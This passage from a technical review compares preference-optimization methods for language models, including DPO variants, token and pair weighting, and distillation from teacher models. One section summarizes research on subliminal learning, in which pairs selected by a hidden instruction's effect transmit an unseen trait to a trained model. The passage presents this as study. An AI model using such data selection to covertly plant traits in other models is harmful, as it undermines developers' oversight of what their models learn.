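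Liu and colleagues come closest to the missing control by testing stronger references in plain DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, Mistral 7B rose from 7.6 on AlpacaEval before preference training to 20.3, almost matching the reference's own 20.6. The best β was 1, a hundred times the best value with the starting model as reference, and the model still scored 18.7 at β = 10. When β is 10, a pair loses nearly all its influence once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 0.3, so the labels can hardly take the policy beyond the reference. Most of the improvement must have come from matching the reference's margins, which is a form of distillation without token selection.

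Selection can still help when the teacher stays the same. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in on-policy distillation with three teacher-student pairs and three mathematics benchmarks. They sampled half the tokens, favoring those where the student was uncertain. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.8 points higher than with training on all tokens in seven of the nine cases, and slightly lower in the other two. Their rule differs from Dong's, but the size of the effect suggests that selection alone is unlikely to produce a nine-point gain.

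### CTPD: a teacher with a different vocabulary

Selective-DPO needs a reference that divides text into the same tokens as the policy. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by matching spans of text. If the teacher splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" while the student splits it into "uns" and "afe", the only boundaries they share are the start and end of the word. The whole word then becomes one span, and each model's probability for the span is the product of the probabilities that model gives to its tokens.

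CTPD (Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation) uses the teacher instead of the starting model as the reference in the loss. It also weights each span using two more copies of the teacher, one trained with forward DPO and the other with reverse DPO, as in TIS-DPO.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for a capable reference because the reference affects how DPO's gradient factor weights the preference pairs. They reason that a poor reference weights the pairs badly, so a capable one should weight them well from the start. The weak step is assuming that a capable reference will weight the pairs well, because even strong references often give the rejected answer the higher probability.

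They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher, and averaged six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table includes the versions in which they replaced one part of the method:

| Method | Source of the weights | Reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | student | 65.6 |
| TIS-DPO | two versions of the student | student | 66.2 |
| CTPD | two versions of the teacher | teacher | 67.4 |
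| CTPD, changed reference | two versions of the teacher | student | 65.3 |
| CTPD, changed weights | two versions of the student | teacher | 65.9 |
| CTPD, changed weights | teacher against student | teacher | 64.5 |

The full method beats TIS-DPO by 1.3 points, and by 0.7 with a 1-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Using the teacher's token weights without the teacher as reference did slightly worse than plain DPO. Using the teacher as reference with the student's token weights did no better than TIS-DPO. The gain appears only when the teacher is the reference and also provides the token weights, and the argument from the gradient factor doesn't explain why. Each setting was run only once, so some of this pattern may be chance.

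The last row is directly relevant to Selective-DPO. The weights in that row come from log π_teacher − log π_student, with the sign flipped for rejected answers. At the first step, this is Dong's score, used as a smooth weight instead of a cutoff. It did worse than plain DPO, probably because the difference between two unrelated models reflects all the ways they differ, including style and spelling, and only some of these concern quality. Comparing two versions of the same teacher removes most of these differences. The test used frozen weights and different benchmarks from Dong's, so it doesn't refute Selective-DPO, but it is a reason to be cautious about using Selective-DPO's score with a reference from another model family.

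### When a stronger teacher teaches worse

Wei and colleagues split a student's shortfall into the teacher's own shortfall and the gap between teacher and student. A larger reference usually reduces the first part but may leave a gap that the student can't close. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.4 on AlpacaEval, as the reference for Mistral 7B. Mistral scored 15.4 with that reference and 16.3 with its own starting model as the reference.

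The clearest evidence comes from on-policy distillation, where the teacher evaluates the student's own text. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst results, and the student's accuracy on a mathematics competition stayed near 2%. They then compared the average of log π_T − log π_θ, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, in correct and incorrect answers. With this teacher, the average was lower in correct answers, so the training signal favored incorrect ones.

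In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that, with the same student, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning did better than one trained without it. The teachers' history may explain the difference. The successful teacher was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so it was closer to the student, and the two models' most likely tokens overlapped more from the start. The researchers also found that even failing teachers gave correct answers higher scores overall, and they attribute the failures to a signal too flat for the student to follow. It is therefore unclear whether a distant teacher gives wrong information or information that the student can't use.

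A teacher can also undo what a student has learned. Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to teach, through distillation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning. Although the teacher had slightly higher benchmark scores, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. The same thing happened when the teacher was an earlier version of the student.

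Student size also matters. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a teacher's signal pointed towards success. For a 0.6B student, the student model itself, when shown a correct solution, gave a signal two to three times better aligned than larger external teachers did. For a 1.7B student, an 8B teacher was best on one of the tasks. Given the 0.6B result, it is somewhat surprising that Dong's 0.5B model gained so much from a 10B reference, although Dong's benchmarks test chat rather than problem-solving.

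*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) does nearly the opposite of Selective-DPO. It gives more weight to teacher tokens that the student is already likely to produce, and reports better mathematical reasoning than strong offline baselines. Importance sampling explains the contrast. If the reference wrote a chosen answer, Selective-DPO's score is minus the logarithm of the importance ratio, so the method keeps the tokens with the smallest ratios. "Not" has a ratio of 1/15 in the first table. The student may learn the most from these tokens, but they also lead to prefixes that it rarely produces.

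### Errors inherited from the reference

Dong acknowledges that a poorly aligned reference may select the wrong tokens. In the medicine example, the reference's low probability for "bleeding" keeps the word out of training. Adding more pairs with the same correction wouldn't help. Recomputing the scores wouldn't either, because only the policy's half changes. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a similar problem with stored teacher evaluations, whose errors persist as training reuses them. Its remedy is to train on problems the teacher solved, measure how this changes the student's probabilities on the problems it failed, and weight those answers accordingly. Scores rose by up to 2.7 points.

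But a teacher that gets answers wrong does not necessarily pass on those mistakes. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared training on problems that two teachers both solved with training on problems that both failed. The teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved the student in both cases, and slightly more on the problems it had failed. The other teacher, trained by the student's own recipe, didn't help even on the problems it had solved. Token probabilities apparently contain useful information about how to reason, even where the final answer is wrong. This is good evidence against judging a reference by its accuracy alone, though a single wrong fact, such as the one about "bleeding", is a different kind of error.

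Selection can also pass on habits that have nothing to do with the labels. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to respond in Spanish and scored ordinary preference pairs by how much the instruction increased the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. They then trained another model on the highest-scoring pairs without giving it the instruction, and it answered in Spanish even though the dataset contained no Spanish. Each pair is only slightly connected to the habit, but the effect adds up when thousands of pairs that lean the same way are selected. It also occurred between different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on such pairs strengthens the intended trait.

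Selective-DPO selects tokens by a similar measure, the difference between the reference's and the policy's log-probabilities. If the reference has a habit that the policy lacks, the selected tokens will tend to favor that habit. This is only an analogy to the work of Aden-Ali and colleagues, who selected whole pairs and induced the habit on purpose.

In the same pair-selection setting, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) found that raising β, which strengthens the penalty for leaving the starting model, made the hidden trait stronger instead of preventing its transfer. At small β, the trait did not transfer at all.

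## Letting the current policy choose the tokens: ConfPO and PORT

Selective-DPO takes half of each token's score from a frozen reference, whereas ConfPO and PORT compute token weights from the current policy alone.

### ConfPO trains on the unlikely tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, build on SimPO, so their loss has no reference policy. They train only on tokens to which the current policy gives a low probability. A token belongs to the selected set S if its probability under π_θ is at or below the average for all tokens in its answer. The loss is

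−log σ( β × (average of log π_θ over S_w) − β × (average of log π_θ over S_l) − γ ),

where S_w and S_l are the selected tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer has to lead. (One table in the paper divides by the length of the whole answer, but the main formula divides by the number of selected tokens.) Training computes these probabilities anyway, so the selection adds no cost.

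Suppose the tokens of the chosen answer in the medicine example have an average probability of 0.65. ConfPO selects "not", which has a probability of 0.02, and skips "the", which has a probability of 0.9. If training raises the probability of "not" above the average, ConfPO stops selecting it, whereas a frozen weight would still reflect a low probability.

Yoon and colleagues justify the method by measuring the gradient of each token's log-probability. A few tokens have very large gradients, while most have small ones. Throughout training, the tokens with large gradients tended to have low probabilities, in both chosen and rejected answers. Yoon and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens provide most of the learning signal.

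Part of this is true by construction, since the gradient size at the logits is 2(1 − p) whether or not the token affected the judge's preference. The skipped tokens have high probability, so they contributed little anyway. For example, if 60% of tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the rest have 0.2, the high-probability tokens contribute only about 9% of the total gradient size. Evidence for the rule therefore has to come from training runs.

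### Results and the opposite selection

The base fine-tunes in the table trained on UltraFeedback's answers from other models, and the Instruct models trained on their own answers. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: DPO | SimPO | ConfPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base fine-tune | 18.1% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
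| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.1% | 37.0% | 39.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, base fine-tune | 25.4% | 27.0% | 28.3% | 15.9% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 43.8% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

ConfPO beats SimPO in every comparison, but its lead in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval is only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the standard deviation of a win rate is about 1.6 points. Without length control, the fine-tuned Llama base model gained 7 points, but its answers were also 50% longer. On Arena-Hard, the lead is larger for models trained on other models' answers than for models trained on their own.

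The controls are better evidence than these small leads. When Yoon and colleagues selected the same share of tokens at random, the two base fine-tunes scored 23.3% and 24.0% on AlpacaEval, below SimPO with all tokens. When they trained only on tokens above the average, the model learned to tell chosen from rejected answers by those tokens, but its win rate stayed flat or fell. Adding ConfPO's rule to DPO, which has a reference in its loss, also raised the base fine-tunes from 18.1% to 23.3% and from 25.4% to 29.4%.

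None of the runs tested a fixed selection made by the starting model before training. Such a selection would match ConfPO's at the first step. The share of selected tokens rose only from about 40% to 45% for Mistral and 49% for Llama, so a fixed selection might have picked many of the same tokens. The results support training on unlikely tokens, but don't show that updating the selection during training helps.

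Online training offers some contrary evidence. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that updates from unlikely tokens disturb the likely ones. Slightly under half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 that training should have made more likely did become more likely. Giving unlikely tokens less weight improved GRPO's result on logic puzzles by 35.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

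*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes such conflicts to the number of updates per batch of answers. Yang and colleagues made two, while a study that favored uncertain tokens made 16. The importance ratios of unlikely tokens spread out fastest, with a variance roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, so after many updates clipping removes many of these tokens. With few updates, unlikely tokens dominate. ConfPO has no clipping, so by this explanation unlikely tokens should harm it, yet it gained from training on them alone. However, the tasks differ, and a rule that works for chat may not work for puzzles.

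### Pushing down what is already unlikely

ConfPO selects tokens by the same rule in chosen and rejected answers. In a chosen answer, training raises a selected token's probability until it passes the average and the token is no longer selected. In a rejected answer, training lowers the probabilities of the selected tokens, so the tokens stay selected and training keeps lowering their probabilities.

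*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a danger called the squeezing effect. Pushing down text that is already improbable moves probability from other answers to whatever the model already rates most likely. The effect grows late in DPO training, when rejected answers have become very unlikely.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, also use the current policy's probabilities, but to weaken these pushes. They multiply the log-ratio of the rejected answer by

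g = σ( 50 × (s − 0.1) ),

where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.3 the gate g is almost 1, and at s = 0.02 it is 0.018. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.9 and of unrelated answers by 27.6. With the gate, chosen answers gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew less, by 8.5 instead of 14.5.

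Mouiche and Bahi did not test ConfPO, and they trained for five or six passes through the data, while Yoon and colleagues trained for one. A single pass may end before the squeezing becomes serious. Still, the case for concentrating on unlikely tokens looks stronger for chosen answers than for rejected ones. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses confidence only on the chosen side, to protect tokens that the model gives too little probability. Weakening this protection lowered F1, an accuracy score, by about one point on each of two tasks that require structured output.

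### PORT compares ranks

PORT starts from the problem of wrong labels. It ranks all the tokens in a batch, from chosen and rejected answers together, by their probability under the current policy. Write F for the share of tokens in the batch that are less likely than a given token. The chosen and rejected tokens at position t then share the weight

w_t = γ × exp( −ρ × (F_l,t − F_w,t) ),

where γ and ρ are constants, and this γ has nothing to do with ConfPO's margin. The weight multiplies the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios. The reference policy remains in those log-ratios but plays no part in the ranks. The caption of one figure in *PORT* gives the exponent a plus sign, but the minus sign in the main formula must be right, because the aim is to reduce the weight where the policy favors the rejected token.

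Suppose "not" has a rank of 0.1 in the medicine example, and the rejected answer has "safe" at the same position, with a rank of 0.7. With the paper's settings of ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5, the weight is 1.5 × exp(−0.18) = 1.25, compared with 1.5 for two tokens of equal rank. The low probability of "not" therefore reduces its weight in PORT, although it is the reason ConfPO selects the token.

The comparison by position is crude because the 40th tokens of two answers usually follow different prefixes, so one can be a comma and the other a key word. Ranks also depend on the rest of the batch. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 39.1% with one pair per batch, 42.8% with four and 44.3% with 16.

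### A bound on the harm from wrong labels

The theory concerns gradient bias, the difference between the average gradient on noisy data with weights and the average gradient on clean data without them. Let η be the probability that a pair's label is flipped, and δ_t the log-ratio of the chosen token at position t minus that of the rejected token. The size of the bias is at most the sum of two terms:

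βK × average of ( η × w_t × size of ∇δ_t ) + C × √( 2 × KL divergence of the reweighted data from the original data ),

where K and C are constants. The first term is the harm from wrong labels, which weights can reduce. The second is the distortion that the weights themselves introduce. Minimizing a trade-off between the two, with λ setting the balance, gives

w_t proportional to exp( −λ × η × size of ∇δ_t ).

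Developers do not know η, and finding the gradient sizes takes a lot of computation, so PORT uses the rank gap instead. On 8,752 tokens with simulated noise, the gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains about a fifth of that quantity's variation. The theory also requires the weights to average 1, but PORT drops this requirement.

A further result gives a sufficient condition for small weight adjustments to reduce the bias. For labels flipped at random with probability ε, the condition is

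ε > average of σ( −implicit reward lead of the correct answer ).

At the start of training, every lead is zero and the right-hand side is one half, so the condition fails for any ε below 50%. If 30% of labels are wrong and all pairs have the same lead, that lead must exceed 0.85 for the condition to hold. Refreshed weights are therefore easiest to justify late in training, but the derivation depends on an independence assumption that the paper makes for the early stage.

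In a second kind of noise, judges make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality. They pick the better answer with probability σ(α × true reward gap), and the condition reduces to α < 1. But this reduction substitutes the policy's implicit reward lead for the true reward gap. If the policy ranks the pair wrongly, the lead is negative and the inequality reverses. The guarantee therefore assumes that the policy already ranks correctly the pairs whose labels it is used to help check.

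### Results with flipped labels

On Anthropic-HH, with random label flips, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other baseline | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 61.8% | 65.9% |

When the noise doubled, PORT lost 2.6 points and DPO lost 5.9. With 40% noise of the second kind, PORT scored 62.5% and the best baseline scored 58.5%. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with 30% of labels flipped, PORT beat the best baseline by 2.8 points on LLaMA2-7B but trailed it by 0.2 on Qwen3-4B.

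The Anthropic-HH tests used only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. PORT also raised the safety rate in these tests from 38% under DPO to 53% at the highest noise level, but that measure is easy to satisfy because even an irrelevant reply can count as harmless. In the paper's example, someone asks how to push a sister into a river, and the PORT model replies with a long ramble about Mother's Day.

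It is also unclear how much the ranks contribute. The gap lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02. Every token counts for more than in DPO, and the heaviest counts at most 1.8 times as much as the lightest. If ρ were zero, the method would be DPO with β = 0.15 instead of the 0.1 that the DPO-based methods used. *PORT* does not report this control, and none of its baselines weighted individual tokens. In its search over settings, tripling γ from 0.5 to 1.5 raised the held-out margin between chosen and rejected answers from 0.09 to 0.31. At γ = 1.5, tripling ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 raised it only from 0.29 to 0.31.

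### What refreshing leaves unsolved

Updating the token weights during training keeps them matched to the policy's probabilities, but the prefixes still come from the data. If a response opens in a way the policy would never write, the policy may assign low probability to every word that follows. ConfPO would then select many of those words, concentrating training on contexts the policy doesn't reach when it generates its own text.

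The weights also come from the model whose mistakes training is supposed to correct. The example below uses made-up probabilities to show how ConfPO can leave an error uncorrected when the model is confident in it. A rejected answer reads "Sure these are safe together", and the judge rejected it because of "safe". The example assumes that each update halves the probability of the selected tokens and changes nothing else. The last row shows the σ term in the shared gradient factor, with β = 1.5 and γ = 1.6, the settings for the Mistral base fine-tune. This row also assumes that the selected tokens of both answers start with the same average log-probability and that the chosen answer doesn't change.

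| | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" (selected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| "these" (selected) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| "are" (skipped) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "safe" (skipped) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "together" (skipped) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average, the cutoff | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Gradient factor | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

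Each update lowers the cutoff, moving it further below the probability of "safe". The pair's influence also fades, because the falling probabilities of "Sure" and "these" reduce its loss. After three updates, the model is much less likely to open its answer this way, but if it reaches "are", the next word is still "safe" 80% of the time.

In real training, the chosen answer can help correct the error. If it contains "not" after a similar prefix, ConfPO selects that word, and raising its probability lowers that of "safe". The error is more likely to persist if the chosen answer doesn't address the same point.

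PORT skips no tokens, so it slows a correction instead of blocking it. With the ranks used earlier, a correct label that prefers "not" to "safe" gets a weight of 1.25. Flipping the label would raise the weight to 1.80. A wrong label that agrees with the policy's mistake therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as a correct one that contradicts it, and the ratio grows if training on wrong labels moves the ranks further apart.

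The paper's diagnostic fits this. Under DPO, the loss curves were similar for 64 pairs that the starting policy separated clearly and 64 that it barely separated, but under PORT the loss fell much faster on the clearly separated pairs. This is useful if the policy judges labels well, and a separate reward model did agree with the correct label on 82.8% of the clearly separated pairs, compared with 59.4% of the others. But the separation score was zero or higher for all 128 pairs, so the test included none in which the starting policy gave the rejected answer the higher average rank, which are the pairs where the policy could learn the most from a correct label.

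A fixed reference can catch some errors that the current policy's confidence would hide. Xu, Sang and colleagues found in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) that a substantial share of wrong answers become much more likely during online training than they were under the reference. They multiply each wrong answer's penalty by 1 + α log(1 + e^c), where c is the average log-ratio of the answer's tokens and α sets the strength. An answer with c = 2 gets a factor of 1 + 2.13α, and one with c = −3 gets 1 + 0.05α. This improved results for three model families in mathematics, where a checker had identified the wrong answers. It would not help with "safe" in the illustration, which has a log-ratio of zero because its probability is 0.80 both before and after training. The comparison detects only errors that training has made more likely.

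## Weighting whole pairs to correct for the moving policy

ConfPO and PORT change how much each token counts, but they still train on answers that the policy would never begin. Weighting whole pairs can reduce the influence of such answers, because the weight depends on the probability of each complete answer. WPO bases the weight on how likely the current policy is to write both answers in a pair, while IS-DPO bases it on how much the two probabilities have changed from their values under the reference policy.

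### WPO counts likely pairs more

DPO treats a pair that the policy could have written itself the same as a pair that only some other model would write. Zhou and colleagues argue that pairs closer to the policy's own output should count more. They reason from a thought experiment. Take a prompt from the dataset and let the current policy write two answers. If the dataset contains the same two answers, keep them with their label, and otherwise discard them. After enough repetitions, each pair in the dataset turns up in proportion to

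π_θ(y_w|x) × π_θ(y_l|x).

Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by this product has the same effect, without generating anything.

The raw product of token probabilities is unworkable as a weight for long answers. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 in one 300-token answer and 0.4 in another, the first answer is about 10²⁹ times as likely. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.4. These weights no longer measure how often the policy would write the answer, so the thought experiment doesn't strictly justify them.

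WPO also adjusts for how widely the policy spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It divides a token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the sum is 0.82, and the less likely token scores 0.12. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 0.1, and each token scores 1. With this adjustment, answers sampled from the policy get weights close to 1, even on prompts where many different tokens are likely.

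Training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which applies WPO to speech models, explains that the model could otherwise lower its loss just by making both answers less likely, which would reduce the weight.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on two kinds of data. One was UltraFeedback, with answers from other models. The other combined five answers from the starting model with one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over five runs:

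| Starting model | Training answers | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base fine-tune | other models' | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | other models' | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base fine-tune | own and GPT-4 Turbo's | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | own and GPT-4 Turbo's | 44.2% | 45.8% |

If WPO works by correcting for text from other models, it should help most when other models wrote all the answers. It did for Llama, but not for Mistral. The adjustment for the number of good options accounts for more than half of the gain in the first row, since WPO scored only 22.0% without it. Adding the weights to other losses also raised scores, by 4.4 points for IPO, 6.2 for KTO, and only 0.4 for SimPO.

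Most of the benefit comes from the rejected answer. Weights based on the rejected answer alone did about as well as full WPO, while weights based on the chosen answer alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This makes sense because there is little to gain from pushing down text that the policy wouldn't write, and the squeezing effect makes it risky. But a chosen answer that the policy wouldn't write may contain exactly what the policy needs to learn. In the medicine example, the chosen answer loses weight because "not" has a probability of 0.02, though the geometric mean keeps this loss small. In a 20-token answer whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.6, the one unlikely word lowers the weight by 16%.

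### The missing denominator

The objection to WPO mentioned earlier comes from Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The full correction would weight each pair by the sequence ratios of both answers:

[π_θ(y_w|x) / μ(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x) / μ(y_l|x)].

WPO keeps only the numerators, which is correct only if μ is uniform. Ackermann and colleagues accept uniformity as a possible assumption when μ is unknown.

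Zhou and colleagues reach a different weight because their thought experiment counts each distinct pair in the dataset once. Suppose again that the data contain nine copies of answer A and one of B, while the policy would produce each half the time. WPO weights A and B equally, so A still makes up 90% of the weighted data. The weights would produce the right balance if the nine copies counted as one. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, but a dataset can easily contain nine similar answers of one kind for every answer of another, and WPO does not correct that imbalance.

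Ackermann and colleagues also tested WPO. They sampled all the training answers from a known starting model and used a large reward model as the judge:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
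| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

They write that WPO consistently improved on DPO despite its incorrect weight. Their table supports this for summaries, where WPO beat DPO in three of four cases, but not for chat, where it did worse in both. Only the table's first row averages several runs. They also used the simple geometric mean, the only version in WPO's public code, so they did not test WPO at its best.

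The correct ratio is hard to use in practice, as their method shows. As the policy moves, they retrain a reward model on the original pairs, weighting each pair by the full ratio. To control the variance, they raise each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 20,000 into 1.01. On Pythia 1B, the method reached a win rate of 71.7%, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO. But PPO without any reweighting reached 67.5% when they measured its KL penalty from a more recent policy instead of the starting model, so the reweighted reward model accounts for only about a third of the gain.

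### IS-DPO divides by the reference

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, do include a denominator, but it is the reference policy. With R_w and R_l again standing for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the pair weight in IS-DPO is

ω = [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] = exp(R_w + R_l).

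The DPO loss depends only on the difference R_w − R_l, but the weight depends on the sum, which falls when both answers lose probability.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the weight by looking at how DPO keeps a policy near its reference. When the log-ratios are small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2)(R_w − R_l) + (β²/8)(R_w − R_l)².

The middle term widens the gap between the two log-ratios, and the squared term narrows it. If the answers come from the trained policy, the squared term has the same average gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. If they come from the reference policy, the gradients match only approximately, and only while the two policies are close. Multiplying by ω restores the match.

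They checked this on a problem with four possible actions. At high β, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL divergence gradient, with or without the weight. At low β, the unweighted gradient sometimes pointed in the opposite direction to the KL gradient, while the weighted one stayed close to it.

IS-DPO also caps ω, because products of ratios can become enormous. The paper gives the formula as max(ω, ε), which would set a minimum. It should be min(ω, ε), since the surrounding text and the abstract of the published NeurIPS version both describe a maximum. With ε = 2.7, the corrected formula gives a pair with a ratio of 20,000 a weight of 2.7 and leaves a ratio of 0.001 unchanged. The printed formula would leave the 20,000 unchanged and raise the 0.001 to 2.7.

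The cap makes the weight less accurate the further the policy moves. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, compares this drift to the way a policy trained on an imperfect reward model drifts from what people wanted.

### When another model wrote the answers

The proof behind IS-DPO assumes that both answers in each pair came from the reference. If another model wrote them, the correct denominator is μ. Zhang and colleagues use μ in the simplest version of PEAR, which weights whole answers.

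The example with answers A and B shows what goes wrong when μ gives A 90% of the time and the trained policy gives it 50% of the time. The table uses weights for single answers, since a pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights. The last column shows A's share of the weighted data, which should be 50%.

| Weight | On A | On B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| π_θ / μ | 0.56 | 5 | 50% |
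| π_θ / π_ref, if the reference gives A 20% of the time | 2.5 | 0.63 | 97% |
| π_θ / π_ref, if the reference gives A 80% of the time | 0.63 | 2.5 | 69% |

In the third row, training has made A more likely than it was under the reference, so IS-DPO raises its weight, even though the data already contain too much of A. The result is worse than using no weights. In the last row, training has moved the policy away from both the reference and the data in the same direction, so the wrong ratio still gives a partial correction.

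The wrong weight equals the correct one multiplied by μ/π_ref, a factor that stays constant during training. In the third row, this factor is 4.5 for A and 0.125 for B. IS-DPO therefore accounts for how far the policy has moved since training began, but not for how far it was from the data at the start.

Pair weights don't change the best fit if the model can match the judge's preference rates on every pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) covers the more general case, in which DPO's optimum depends separately on the sampling distribution and the reference policy. If judges usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example, no set of scores can match all three preferences. The best fit then depends on how often each pair appears, and wrong weights change it.

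### Estimating the missing factor

The error can also be repaired, at least roughly. The correct ratio splits into two parts:

π_θ / μ = (π_θ / π_ref) × (π_ref / μ).

Training already computes the first part. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate the second part with a classifier trained to distinguish the starting model's answers from those in an existing dataset. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an answer an 80% chance of coming from the starting model, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method doesn't need token probabilities from μ. They fit the classifier on one part of the data and use it on another, so that it doesn't score examples it has memorized.

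Their method, DIPO, generates new answers during training and has a cheap but biased AI judge compare them. It then estimates the judge's bias from a smaller set of reliably labeled pairs, weighted by the ratio above. In one test on summaries, they set the classifier's part to 1, which leaves the reference in the denominator, as in IS-DPO:

| Method and denominator | Win rate, Claude Haiku as judge | Win rate, GPT as judge |
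|---|---|---|
| DIPO, reference | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| DIPO, estimated μ | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DIPO with an extra term for the reliable labels, reference | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| DIPO with an extra term for the reliable labels, estimated μ | 75.8% | 72.2% |

The estimated denominator does better in all four comparisons, but each gain is under two points, and each win rate has a margin of error of more than one point. The wrong denominator was fairly harmless here because Xia and colleagues limited its effect by clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. Widening the limits to 0.7 and 1.43 lowered every score, even with the estimated μ. IS-DPO has a looser upper limit and no lower limit, so the same error could harm its results more.

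### Summaries, dialogue and instructions

Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, first to label the training pairs and later to compare each model's summaries with the chosen ones. This setup is artificial, but it shows when a policy starts to get worse by the standard it was supposed to learn.

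With β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data, then declined while moving further from the reference. Among the rivals, only χPO, which penalizes such movement more heavily, did not follow this pattern. IS-DPO kept improving or leveled off, at a much lower KL divergence. Of the caps tested, a moderate one did best, with a win rate of about 92%. It limited each pair's weight to about 2.7 times its starting value (a log cap of 1.0).

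On dialogue and instructions, the results are closer:

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation of chosen answers | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

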